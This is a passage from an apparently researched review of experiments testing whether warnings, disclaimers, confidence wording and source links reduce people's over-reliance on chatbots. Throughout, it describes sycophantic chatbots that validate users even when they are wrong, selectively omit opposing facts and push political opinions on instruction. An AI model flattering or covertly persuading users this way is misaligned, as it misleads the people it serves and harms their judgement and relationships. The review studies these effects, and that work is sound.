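In the 2026 banner experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues studied 2,610 people who had been through a quarrel of this sort. Participants first confirmed that they had experienced something very similar to one of four situations, such as leaving someone out or getting involved in someone else's business. They then discussed their own dispute with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had told the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and not to suggest an apology or any other step unless the user asked about one.

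A control group saw no banner. A second group read only that the chatbot was AI and not human, the kind of notice that some states now require on companion chatbots. A third group read that it was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth group read the same warning plus a sentence about the harm this had done to people's relationships and well-being. The banner stayed above the chat throughout. The researchers wrote it, but participants saw it as part of the chatbot's own page, so it was closer to a disclaimer than a third-party warning.

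The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The two warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. Trust in its morals fell by a *d* of 0.18 with the shorter warning and 0.16 with the longer one. Trust in its performance and belief in its objectivity each fell by 0.11 with either warning. People's wish to use it again fell by 0.15 with the shorter warning and 0.11 with the longer one.

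In the remaining questions, people rated whether they had been in the right in the quarrel, and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. Neither warning changed these ratings significantly. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings can change how people see a sycophantic chatbot without reducing its influence, and so may give a false sense of protection.

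The researchers class the ratings about the quarrel as behavioural outcomes, but they did not observe whether anyone apologised. The experiment therefore compares users' opinions of the chatbot with their opinions of their own conduct.

### How firm is the gap?

Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues chose 0.15 as the smallest effect that mattered. They would accept that a warning made no meaningful difference only if the 95% interval ruled out a helpful effect that large. The table shows the results under this rule. Positive numbers mean that the banner reduced the chatbot's influence.

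| Banner | Outcome | Effect (*d*) | 95% interval | Rules out 0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI notice | Less sure of being right | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.15 | Borderline |
| AI notice | More willing to make amends | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 | Yes |
| Shorter warning | Less sure of being right | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 | No |
| Shorter warning | More willing to make amends | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 | No |
| Longer warning | Less sure of being right | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 | No |
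| Longer warning | More willing to make amends | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.09 | Yes |

Only one of the four results for the two warnings meets the standard. The other three are compatible with both no effect and an effect the researchers would have considered worthwhile.

Combining the two warned groups gives a more precise estimate. If each of the four groups had about 650 people, the warnings made people less sure of being right by about 0.085 (interval −0.01 to 0.18). The effect on willingness to make amends was about 0.025 (interval −0.07 to 0.12). So the warnings probably did little to make people more willing to make amends, but they may have made people slightly less sure they were right.

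The supposed gap between opinion and influence is even harder to establish. The shorter warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 (*p* = 0.035) and people's certainty of being right by 0.08 (*p* = 0.15). Only the first result is statistically significant, but the two differ by just 0.03. A randomly chosen warned person has about a 53% chance of giving a lower rating than a randomly chosen unwarned person for objectivity, and about a 52% chance for certainty of being right.

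Showing that a warning changes opinion more than influence requires testing the difference between the two effects. The largest difference in this experiment comes from the longer warning, which lowered moral trust by 0.16 and had essentially no effect on amends. The difference is 0.17, with an interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.32 if the two ratings are unrelated. This interval barely excludes zero, which will often happen by chance for the largest of many differences.

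The warnings also changed opinions of the chatbot so little that any effect of those changes was probably small. If trusting the chatbot one standard deviation less made people 0.3 standard deviations less sure that they were right, a warning that lowered trust by 0.18 standard deviations would lower their certainty by only about 0.05 standard deviations. Researchers would need more than 5,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

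Every group talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment doesn't measure how much influence a warning could have removed. Earlier experiments suggest that the chatbot had some influence. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a conflict with a flattering chatbot were less willing to repair the conflict than people who talked to one that didn't flatter them.

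Nobody judged who had been at fault in the disputes. If the investor was right to refuse her brother, a warning that makes her less sure of that does not help her. The ideal warning would make people doubt themselves only when they were in the wrong. The averages in this experiment could hide such an effect or mix it with needless doubt among people who had behaved well.

A larger experiment could show more clearly whether a warning changes people's opinion of a chatbot more than it changes the chatbot's influence on them. Suppose 4,000 people took part, half of them were warned, and the warning lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.25 but its influence by only 0.05. The 95% intervals would run from about 0.19 to 0.31 for objectivity and from about −0.01 to 0.11 for influence. Because these intervals don't overlap, the researchers could conclude that the warning had a larger effect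 on opinion than on influence.

Even with that result, trust could still matter. Under the same assumption as before, a fall of 0.25 in people's opinion of the chatbot would reduce its influence by about 0.08, which is within the second range. Influence clearly wouldn't fall one for one with opinion, but the two could still be weakly connected. A warning would then have to damage a chatbot's reputation badly before it noticeably affected anyone's views.

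Marvel and Ju (2026), in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, studied political discussions. Ibrahim and colleagues report that warning labels in this study did not reduce a sycophantic chatbot's ability to make people overconfident. This agrees with the banner experiment, although people may hold political opinions more firmly than opinions about a family quarrel.

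### Distrusting the source but believing the article

Something similar can happen without flattery. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) gave American adults a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone. ChatGPT wrote the article, and the researchers made some edits. One group first read a 174-word passage explaining why AI-generated information can be biased or false. This is a form of inoculation, in which people learn how they might be misled before anyone tries it. After the article and a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated their agreement with seven statements about the economy and their trust in AI-generated information.

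The first experiment had 603 participants in six groups. The passage lowered trust in AI by about 0.4 standard deviations, more than twice as much as any banner did, but it didn't significantly reduce the article's effect on what people thought about the economy. A second experiment had the same result.

One reason may be that people paid little attention to who had written the article. It was equally persuasive whether the byline named a human or ChatGPT. If readers don't give an argument extra weight because of its source, discrediting the source won't make the argument less persuasive. Spearing and colleagues also point out that people who deeply distrust AI may still accept its output when it fits what they already believe. A sycophantic chatbot produces output that fits its user's beliefs.

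With about a hundred people in each group, though, the first experiment had only about a 29% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. A later experiment, reported in *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation*, did find an effect. In it, 400 people read either a neutral article or a misleading AI-generated one about the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some first read an explanation of how AI can mislead, and others read the explanation and did an educational activity. Both approaches reduced trust in AI and weakened, but didn't eliminate, the misleading article's effect on people's beliefs. Adding the activity produced larger reductions. People may know less about nanoparticles than about taxes, and so have fewer opinions of their own for a misleading article to support, but no experiment has compared the two subjects.

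In Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, debunking, or correcting particular claims after people had encountered them, reduced the article's influence, which the general passage about AI had not done. Only people who received both the passage and the correction showed no remaining influence from the article.

It makes sense that a correction would work where distrust did not. A reader who learns that AI is unreliable still remembers the article's argument and has nothing to replace it with, whereas a correction gives her a reason to reject it. In the savings limit example, the investor could lose much of her faith in the chatbot and still pay in last year's amount, because it is the only figure she has. Telling her this year's limit would solve the problem without changing her opinion of the chatbot. But a correction requires someone to know which claim is wrong.

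### When people expect an argument

Psychologists had good reason to expect more from warnings, because people who know someone is about to try to persuade them often resist. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined the results of experiments in which people learned, at most fifteen minutes ahead, that they would face an argument against their own position. Those who then received the argument tended to resist it, apparently by thinking of support for what they already believed. Benoit's earlier synthesis of 12 studies found an average correlation of 0.18 between being warned and resisting, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.37. This is roughly four times the banners' effect on people's certainty that they were right.

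A warning can also temporarily have the opposite effect. When the subject mattered less to people, those who expected a persuasive argument moved towards it before hearing it. Wood and Quinn think this was to avoid feeling gullible later, since someone who already partly agrees can't be won over. In earlier studies they cite, people returned to their original position if the argument was cancelled. A researcher who measured opinions between the warning and the argument could therefore conclude that warnings make people easier to persuade, even though measuring after the argument would show resistance.

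Reactance may partly explain why forewarning works. People who are warned that a message is designed to change their minds may feel that the persuader is threatening their freedom to think what they like. Under the third view, the same feeling makes users resist the person who warns them, but here it would make the warning more effective because people would resent the persuader instead.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that forewarning can work against chatbots too. They ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom read a short warning before talking to a chatbot about politics. The warning explained that AI systems can sound confident without being balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The researchers had in fact told the chatbot to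 change people's minds. It argued against each person's starting position, except when that position was near the middle of the scale, in which case it pushed the person in a random direction.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The outcome was an average of four attitude questions and a choice of which of two charities should receive a $100 donation, which came close to measuring behaviour. The warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale (interval 0.7 to 2.9). In the second experiment, 1,216 people each discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced the change in their answers by 3.2 points, but that estimate was less certain and fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.053).

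Across both experiments, Orchinik and Rand calculate that warnings cut persuasion by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. The pooled reduction was about 2 points, while unwarned people moved by an average of about 8, which suggests a cut of only a quarter. The two calculations differ because they weight the experiments differently. By either one, a warning of a few sentences usefully reduced persuasion.

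People's trust in generative AI did not fall significantly. The estimate was a drop of 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, with an interval from a drop of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7. Influence fell while opinion barely moved, which looks like the reverse of the sycophancy results. But a non-significant result doesn't rule out a real drop in trust, and the question was about AI in general, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the particular chatbot people had just used. Someone could reasonably come to distrust one chatbot on one political topic without thinking less of AI as a whole.

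A plausible reason for the difference is which side the chatbot took. The topic is unlikely to explain it, because Marvel and Ju's participants also discussed politics. Orchinik and Rand's participants faced a chatbot that disagreed with them, so once warned, they had a motive to resist it and could draw on the reasons for their existing views. The investor's chatbot agrees with her about her brother, so to resist it she would have to argue against herself. Forewarning normally prompts people to defend what they already think, which would lead her to defend the view she shares with the chatbot.

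No published experiment appears to have tested this directly. Researchers could give all participants the same warning about one-sided answers and randomly assign the chatbot to argue for or against each person's view. If the explanation is right, the warning should reduce the chatbot's influence on participants much more when it argues against their view.

### Why flattery might survive a warning

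Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may influence people through feelings that a warning doesn't change. Their participants rated how far the chatbot made them feel understood, validated and cared for, and neither warning detectably lowered those ratings. The investor may decide that the chatbot is biased and still feel comforted by the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite Chan and Sengupta (2010), who studied flattery between people and found that it continued to affect people's behaviour even when they recognised it as insincere.

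Other research shows that people value this comfort. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which people enjoyed a sycophantic chatbot because it made them feel validated. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed posts and comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users had worked out that ChatGPT flattered them, for example by giving it bad business ideas or pretending to be someone else. Some found this infuriating. Others, often people dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted the affirmation anyway, so a warning about sycophancy may be irrelevant to them even if it is true.

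None of this proves that feeling understood changes people's minds. The warning could simply have been too weak to change either their feelings or their certainty. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, varied the chatbot's manner instead of warning people about it. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of a chatbot. People rated the version that put accuracy before agreement as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. How often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions, though users of the accuracy-first version were more likely than users of the ordinary chatbot to become less confident. With about fifty people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on opinions. Still, the results suggest that how much people like a chatbot is a poor guide to how it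 affects their views.

People may also accept that the warning is true for others but doubt that the chatbot sways them. Psychologists call this the third-person effect. The investor might think that flattery works on insecure people and that she is too level-headed to fall for it. The banner addressed the reader as "you" but described the chatbot's general behavior, and Ibrahim and colleagues think it may not have convinced people that they were personally at risk.

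She could also admit that flattery works on her and still believe she had earned this particular praise. The banner makes that easy, because a chatbot that agrees "even when you are wrong" also agrees when you are right, and most people describing a quarrel already believe they were right. Rathje and colleagues describe users as blind to sycophancy, which is what we would expect if flattery usually seemed fair to them.

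How much the warning ought to change her mind depends on how sure she was to begin with. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, the published version of the 2025 paper, tested chatbots on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When other people's consensus was that the writer had, the chatbots still took the writer's side 51% of the time. Suppose they also back 90% of people who behaved well, and the investor thinks there is a 60% chance that she did. If she takes the chatbot for a fair judge that would back only 10% of people in the wrong, its support should make her 93% sure. If she has read and believed the warning, and knows the figure is 51%, her confidence should rise only to

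(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.51) ≈ 73%.

The warning should matter a great deal to someone with real doubts. But if she was already 95% sure, she would end up 99% sure without the warning and 97% sure with it. An experiment on confident people would find almost no effect, even if they all believed the warning and reasoned perfectly. Researchers could test this by checking whether warnings have a larger effect on people who begin unsure.

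Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a warning might make people feel they understand how the chatbot works, and that this false confidence might lead them to rely on it more. Their results give this idea little support. The warned groups were, if anything, slightly less sure of being right than the control group, whereas they should have been more sure if the idea were correct.

The best explanation for all these results may be that a warning doesn't supply what the chatbot left out. In an exploratory analysis, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or to consider that person's point of view. Suppose five facts favour the investor in her quarrel and five favour her brother, and the chatbot mentions four of hers and none of his. She can discount what she heard because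 she knows the chatbot is biased, but she still hasn't thought about the facts it omitted, such as the money he lent her six years ago. This would also explain why debunking helped in Spearing and colleagues' experiment, since a correction adds the missing information.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that a sycophantic chatbot misleads people by returning evidence chosen to fit what they already believe. Each piece of evidence can be accurate, so checking the facts may not reveal a problem. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of long conversations in which even a perfectly rational user can become confident of something false. According to *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots encourage emotional attachment,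 the model implies that neither warning users about sycophancy nor stopping the chatbot from making things up is enough to prevent this. These results concern an imaginary user and depend on the model's assumptions, but they show that a warning could fail even when the user isn't careless, vain or stubborn.

In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann described earlier, real users who had not been warned made slightly better decisions after talking to a sycophantic chatbot, and were more confident in them. But more than a third of the considerations that chatbot raised did not favour the user's leaning, and people could use those to correct themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues had told their chatbot to treat the user as right throughout, so their participants had very little besides the warning to help them do this.

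## Do specific warnings work better than general ones?

The banners warned about sycophancy but didn't identify which of the chatbot's sentences to doubt. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is even vaguer because it applies equally to every answer. A more specific notice could tell the investor that chatbots often give outdated tax limits, that this answer is a guess, or where to find the official figure. If users ignore general warnings because checking everything isn't worth the trouble, specific warnings should work better.

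### The line under the chat box

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the familiar warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses. They then saw feedback, labelled as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could switch. One randomly chosen group also saw a prominent notice that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The researchers added this notice themselves, but it imitated the maker's own disclaimer. The study measured behaviour, but only on written cases.

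Students switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The title is stronger than this result supports. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. If 15.3% of unwarned students switch, the true figure for warned students could be anywhere from about 8% to 32%, so the data are consistent with a warning that halves the chatbot's influence or one that doubles it.

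The students also took very little of the advice. In earlier experiments with advisers of all kinds, people moved on average about 30% of the way towards the adviser's answer, twice as far as these students did. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a warning could hardly reduce it. The investor, who has accepted twenty answers in a row, has much more trust to lose. The trial also can't show whether the warning reduces over-reliance, because the researchers had made every case fit both diagnoses, so a student who switched was not accepting wrong advice.

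Opinions seem about as hard to shift. In *The Transparency Trap*, people rated their trust in pieces of advice at 3.94 out of 5 on average, and ratings were generally high whatever the disclaimer.

### Settling what Bo and colleagues found

The best evidence that a general disclaimer can help comes from the law-school logic questions in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, but accounts of that experiment conflict. In the abstract, Bo and colleagues report that the three changes to the advice reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. In the discussion, they report that the disclaimer reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Blanchard and colleagues call the experiment the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour.

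The detailed results below for the logic questions cover only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the unchanged advice.

| Form of the advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62* |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38%* | 1.35 |
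| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37%* | 1.54 |

The disclaimer improved the ratio (*p* = 0.04), but the fall in wrong advice accepted was borderline (*p* = 0.05), and the rise in right advice accepted could easily be chance (*p* = 0.2). So the claim that the disclaimer reduced both kinds of mistake is too strong. The description by Blanchard and colleagues fits the results even less well, because people given the disclaimer did not rate the advice as significantly less accurate and, if anything, changed their behaviour more than their opinions.

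Even the improved ratio is modest evidence. Bo and colleagues tested the ratio twelve times across the two tasks, so a single result at *p* = 0.04 would not be surprising by chance. The proportion of people who ended up with the right answer did not differ significantly between the groups.

The results differed again in the second task, which was guessing the number of beans or sweets in a jar. Someone who guesses 400, reads advice of 600 and settles on 500 has moved halfway, so the researchers had to decide how much movement counted as acceptance. When they counted only people who adopted the advice almost completely, the disclaimer reduced acceptance of bad advice from 32% to 21% (*p* = 0.02). Acceptance of good advice also fell, from 47% to 39%, but not significantly. When they counted any movement, the disclaimer had no significant effect.

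Leaving the answer unstated had its largest effects on this task. Participants had to finish the sum themselves, and many apparently didn't. When any movement toward the advice is counted, acceptance of bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but acceptance of good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Both changes were significant, and together they suggest that participants became warier of advice in general.

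Highlighting is the most specific of the three changes, since it points to particular words, yet it raised the ratio least on the logic questions. One problem may be that a model can give a word a low probability just because several others would fit equally well. A reader who takes the highlighted words for likely errors will then check the wrong words.

All these figures come from advice that was wrong about half the time, so being wary helped. Per 100 disagreements on the logic questions, people would handle about 55 correctly with unchanged advice, 57 with highlighting and 64 with the disclaimer. If the chatbot were wrong in only 10 of the 100, and people's rates of accepting right and wrong advice stayed the same, they would handle 64 correctly with unchanged advice, 70 with the disclaimer and only 53 with highlighting. Highlighting could therefore do real damage with a more accurate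 chatbot, even though it looks harmless here.

The two experiments on general disclaimers are consistent with each other. Bo and colleagues' participants accepted more than half of the wrong advice, so a warning could reduce how much they accepted, whereas the medical students rejected nearly everything. Bo and colleagues also cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on incorrect guidance. But participants in their own experiment saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues expect it to work best on new users and in short conversations, before people learn to ignore it.

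### Naming the questions a tool gets wrong

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested what happens when people are told where a tool fails. In the experiment, 225 crowdworkers each did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite photographs or identifying birds. Some worked alone, others saw an AI's suggested answers, and a third group saw the suggestions along with notices about the AI's weak spots. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control exactly where it failed.

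Everyone judged 30 items. The AI was right 95% of the time on 20 of them. The other ten came from two categories, such as two species of wren or two of woodpecker, and the AI was right on two of the five items in one category and one of the five in the other. The third group saw a notice only on those ten items, along the lines of "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The notice appeared next to the suggestion as part of the tool, so it was a disclaimer. The researchers measured people's answers.

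On the reviews, people with the notices did better than people working alone by 6 to 22 percentage points (95% interval), and on the birds by 0 to 16 points. They did no better on the satellite photographs, where people were already about 90% accurate alone and could see the AI's mistakes for themselves. The more relevant comparison is with people who saw the AI's suggestions but no notices, and that overall difference was not significant on any task. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a worthwhile benefit.

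Across the six troublesome categories, the notices clearly helped in one, the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart on their own, but they did worse when the AI gave them a wrong suggestion, and the notice brought their accuracy back up. In the fake review task, the notice didn't significantly improve accuracy on reviews with more than three exclamation marks, even though the AI was right on only one in five of them. Since a review is either genuine or fake, anyone who believed the notice could have been right four times out of five by choosing the opposite of the AI's suggestion. Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't know what to do with the information, so even a precise warning may need to include an instruction.

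Cabrera and colleagues attribute much of the overall gain to the items without a notice. If people know where the AI fails, they can rely on it more elsewhere. That is an advantage over a general warning, though the extra reliance was not statistically clear either. But a notice that lists only some of a tool's weaknesses may make people trust the tool more where it has unlisted ones.

Cabrera and colleagues' design comes closer than most to comparing a specific warning with a general one. They told everyone who used the AI that it was 90% accurate, which amounts to a general warning that it errs one time in ten, though it actually erred on eight of the 30 items. But the specific notices appeared when people were making a decision, while the general statement came at the start, so timing may explain some of the woodpecker result. The notices did not significantly change how much people trusted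 the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again.

A specific warning makes checking practical for the investor. Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong, and 12 of the errors fall among 50 answers that quote a tax limit. With the same three-minute checks as before, checking everything takes about 188 minutes per error caught. Checking only the tax limits takes about 16 minutes per error caught, though it misses the eight errors elsewhere. Cabrera and colleagues recommend notices that are short, give instructions and cover only common or serious failures. "Chatbots often give last year's savings limit, so look it up on the government's website" would meet those criteria. Somebody would have to test chatbots regularly to know that the warning was still true.

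### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

A chatbot could also show how confident it is in each answer. Language models assign a probability to each possible answer, which gives some information about this, but their usual wording doesn't show it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied how much people miss by showing 301 Americans questions with a model's answers and asking how likely each answer was to be right.

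One of the study's measures was how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' own probabilities scored 75% to 78%, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% to 60%. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording so that answers began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in an answer when the phrase sounded more certain. To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the ratings where the phrase happened to match the model's probability. People judged the reliability of these answers substantially more accurately. This benefit was simulated from real ratings, since nobody in the experiment used a chatbot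 that chose its phrases this way.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge its answers, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. The questions were hard and participants could use only what they already knew, so they could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing a better one. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

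The investor is better placed because she can look up a savings limit in a minute. "I'm not sure this is the current figure" could be enough to send her to the official site. But this warning depends on some signal in the model that its answer might be wrong. Even in this experiment, a wrong answer had a higher probability than a right one in roughly a quarter of pairs. If a chatbot gave last year's limit a high probability, the investor would see no warning.

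### Why sources help and explanations can mislead

Sources give users a way to find the right answer, which Steyvers and colleagues' participants lacked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared sources with explanations. In the study, 308 American adults answered difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers included a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The researchers measured behaviour by recording the answer each person submitted, but participants had little at stake.

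| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or links, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Compared with that baseline, explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a good warning should.

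Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the correct answer was correct, then why the incorrect answer was correct, and it produced an explanation both times. This suggests why the explanations mislead. By Bayes' theorem, a fluent explanation that would appear whichever answer was true is no evidence for either, but it still makes an answer feel complete. When Theta was right and gave no links, an explanation cut the share of people who would have asked a follow-up question from 71% to 28%.

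A link leads to something the chatbot didn't write, so what the user finds there can contradict the chatbot. A link also makes checking faster. If it cuts a check from three minutes to thirty seconds, checking every answer becomes worthwhile when a mistake would waste about half an hour, rather than only when it would waste three hours.

Most participants (189 of 308) still never clicked on a link, and people opened one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though the people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with. Nearly two-thirds of them submitted the wrong answer in those cases, even though the links led to real and generally accurate pages.

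Links can also reassure people who never open them. Several participants wrote that they found an answer more credible just because it had sources, and Biswas and Lin cite experimental evidence that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer. An ordinary chatbot may link to a page that is out of date or doesn't contain the claim.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer they were meant to support. In the Brazil example, Theta wrongly answered yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, making Brazil's share roughly half. People still agreed with these contradicted answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally in particular questions, so differences between the questions may explain part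 of the gap.

Links alone were the best protection against wrong answers, but people rated answers with both links and an explanation as better justified. That combination may also work better with a more reliable chatbot. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, they would have answered about 74% of questions correctly with both, 72% with explanations alone and 69% with links alone.

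### How far the evidence goes

In their June 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. They find more targeted information promising, though the evidence so far is limited. They think the useful distinction is between notices that direct people to riskier content and notices that only remind them that errors are possible.

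The individual experiments support a weaker version of this claim. The review says that Cabrera and colleagues' notices improved error checking and appropriate reliance across three domains, but the notices clearly beat the AI's suggestions alone in only one category of one task. Steyvers and colleagues improved people's judgements but not their answers. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the general disclaimer outperformed the more specific highlighting. Specific warnings help when they point to real errors that people can do something about, as they could with the woodpeckers.

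Few experiments show how a cue works. Only six of the 18 studies in the review examine verification, and even fewer examine skepticism. If warned users accept fewer wrong answers, researchers usually can't tell whether the users noticed something odd, looked up the answer or became warier in general. Checking is also hard to measure. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, most people abandoned the survey after the introduction because of the browser extension that tracked whether they checked answers.

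Blanchard and colleagues found no experiment that compared how closely people scrutinise different kinds of content, which is the bigger gap in the evidence. A study of medical answers, for example, cannot show whether people check them more carefully than they check recipes. Nobody has tested the assumption behind topic-specific warnings, which is that people will check those topics more carefully without checking others less carefully.

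A fairly simple experiment could test whether specific warnings work better than general ones. Researchers would give regular chatbot users questions about figures that change every year and about stable facts, with errors in the answers to both. One group would read that chatbots make mistakes, another would read that they often give out-of-date figures, and a third would see no notice. Both notices would appear at the same time and in the same place. If the specific notice works as its supporters hope, the second group should check more of the changing figures and catch more of the errors in them. Researchers could also see whether that group missed more errors in the stable facts, which would show whether the notice had made people complacent about them.

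### The disappearing medical disclaimer

Chatbots have largely stopped giving one of the notices that researchers have been testing, the medical disclaimer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to successive models three times each. They counted answers that explicitly said the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3% for the only 2022 model they tested to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

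They also reported that the disclaimer rate for medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure doesn't match their results for individual models. One of the four 2025 models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, attached a disclaimer to 69% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images. A simple average across the four models would be about 10%.

The count for written questions has limits too. Sharma and colleagues did not include advice to see a doctor. They also tested the models through developer interfaces, so their count leaves out any permanent notice on a chatbot's own page. The newest models they tested date from early 2025 and have since been followed by newer ones. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, July 2026) cited the decline but also other publications that found disclaimers in about 70% to 100% of chatbots' health answers. Different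 definitions may explain some of that difference.

As a rough estimate, suppose medical disclaimers cut acceptance of wrong advice by 12 percentage points, as the disclaimer on Bo and colleagues' logic questions did. When they appeared on 26.3% of answers, they would have reduced acceptance by about 3 points overall. Now that they appear on about 1%, nearly all of that reduction is gone. If the true effect is closer to what Kıyak and colleagues measured, almost nothing has been lost. Neither experiment is precise enough to rule out a 3-point loss, which would matter across millions of medical questions.

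Even before disclaimers declined, they were also badly placed. The 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, attached one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health, 13.7% of its answers about emergencies, and only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions.

Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the question. Putting one on every answer risks habituation, but adapting it to the question is more promising. Denecke and Gabarron also call for warnings about particular symptoms, although their study didn't test whether these work better than general ones. They asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, what they would do after reading 15 short medical exchanges with a chatbot. The share who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50% to 89% with a disclaimer and from about 41% to 88% without one.

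Those figures record what participants said they would do, and the exchanges differed in much more than the disclaimer, so they cannot show what effect the disclaimer had. People seem to have responded mainly to the advice. The 89% came from an exchange in which the chatbot told someone with worsening heartburn to ignore it, which most participants could see was wrong. The 50% came from accurate advice about a harmless rash. In an exchange about chest pain, the chatbot said "This could be a heart attack" and told the user to call the emergency services. A patient would have known what to do from the first two sentences, before reaching the generic disclaimer.

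## Does it matter who gives the warning?

As chatbots drop their medical disclaimers, outsiders such as doctors, regulators and journalists have to do more of the warning. This could matter even if the wording stays the same, because people judge a warning partly by who gives it.

The investor might ask whether the people warning her know the subject, are independent of the company, and are on the side of people like her, and what they stand to gain. OpenAI has better data than anyone on how often ChatGPT errs, but it also sells the product. The FCA is independent and knows the savings rules, though she may doubt that its staff know much about chatbots. A friend who uses the same chatbot for the same purpose is someone like her, but has seen only a few dozen answers.

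She can dismiss the company's warning as legal cover, and the regulator's as the work of people who dislike the chatbot or have never used it. Either way, she is assuming that they would have warned her however reliable it was. If she is right, then by Bayes' theorem their warnings should not change her estimate of its reliability. In the earlier calculation, twenty good answers left her believing there was a 40.5% chance that the chatbot makes a serious error in 2% of uses rather than 0.1%. A warning from a testing body that is five times as likely to warn about a chatbot with the higher error rate should raise that to about 77%. By the same reasoning, a warning from a friend who recommended the chatbot should worry her more than one from a columnist who has always hated AI.

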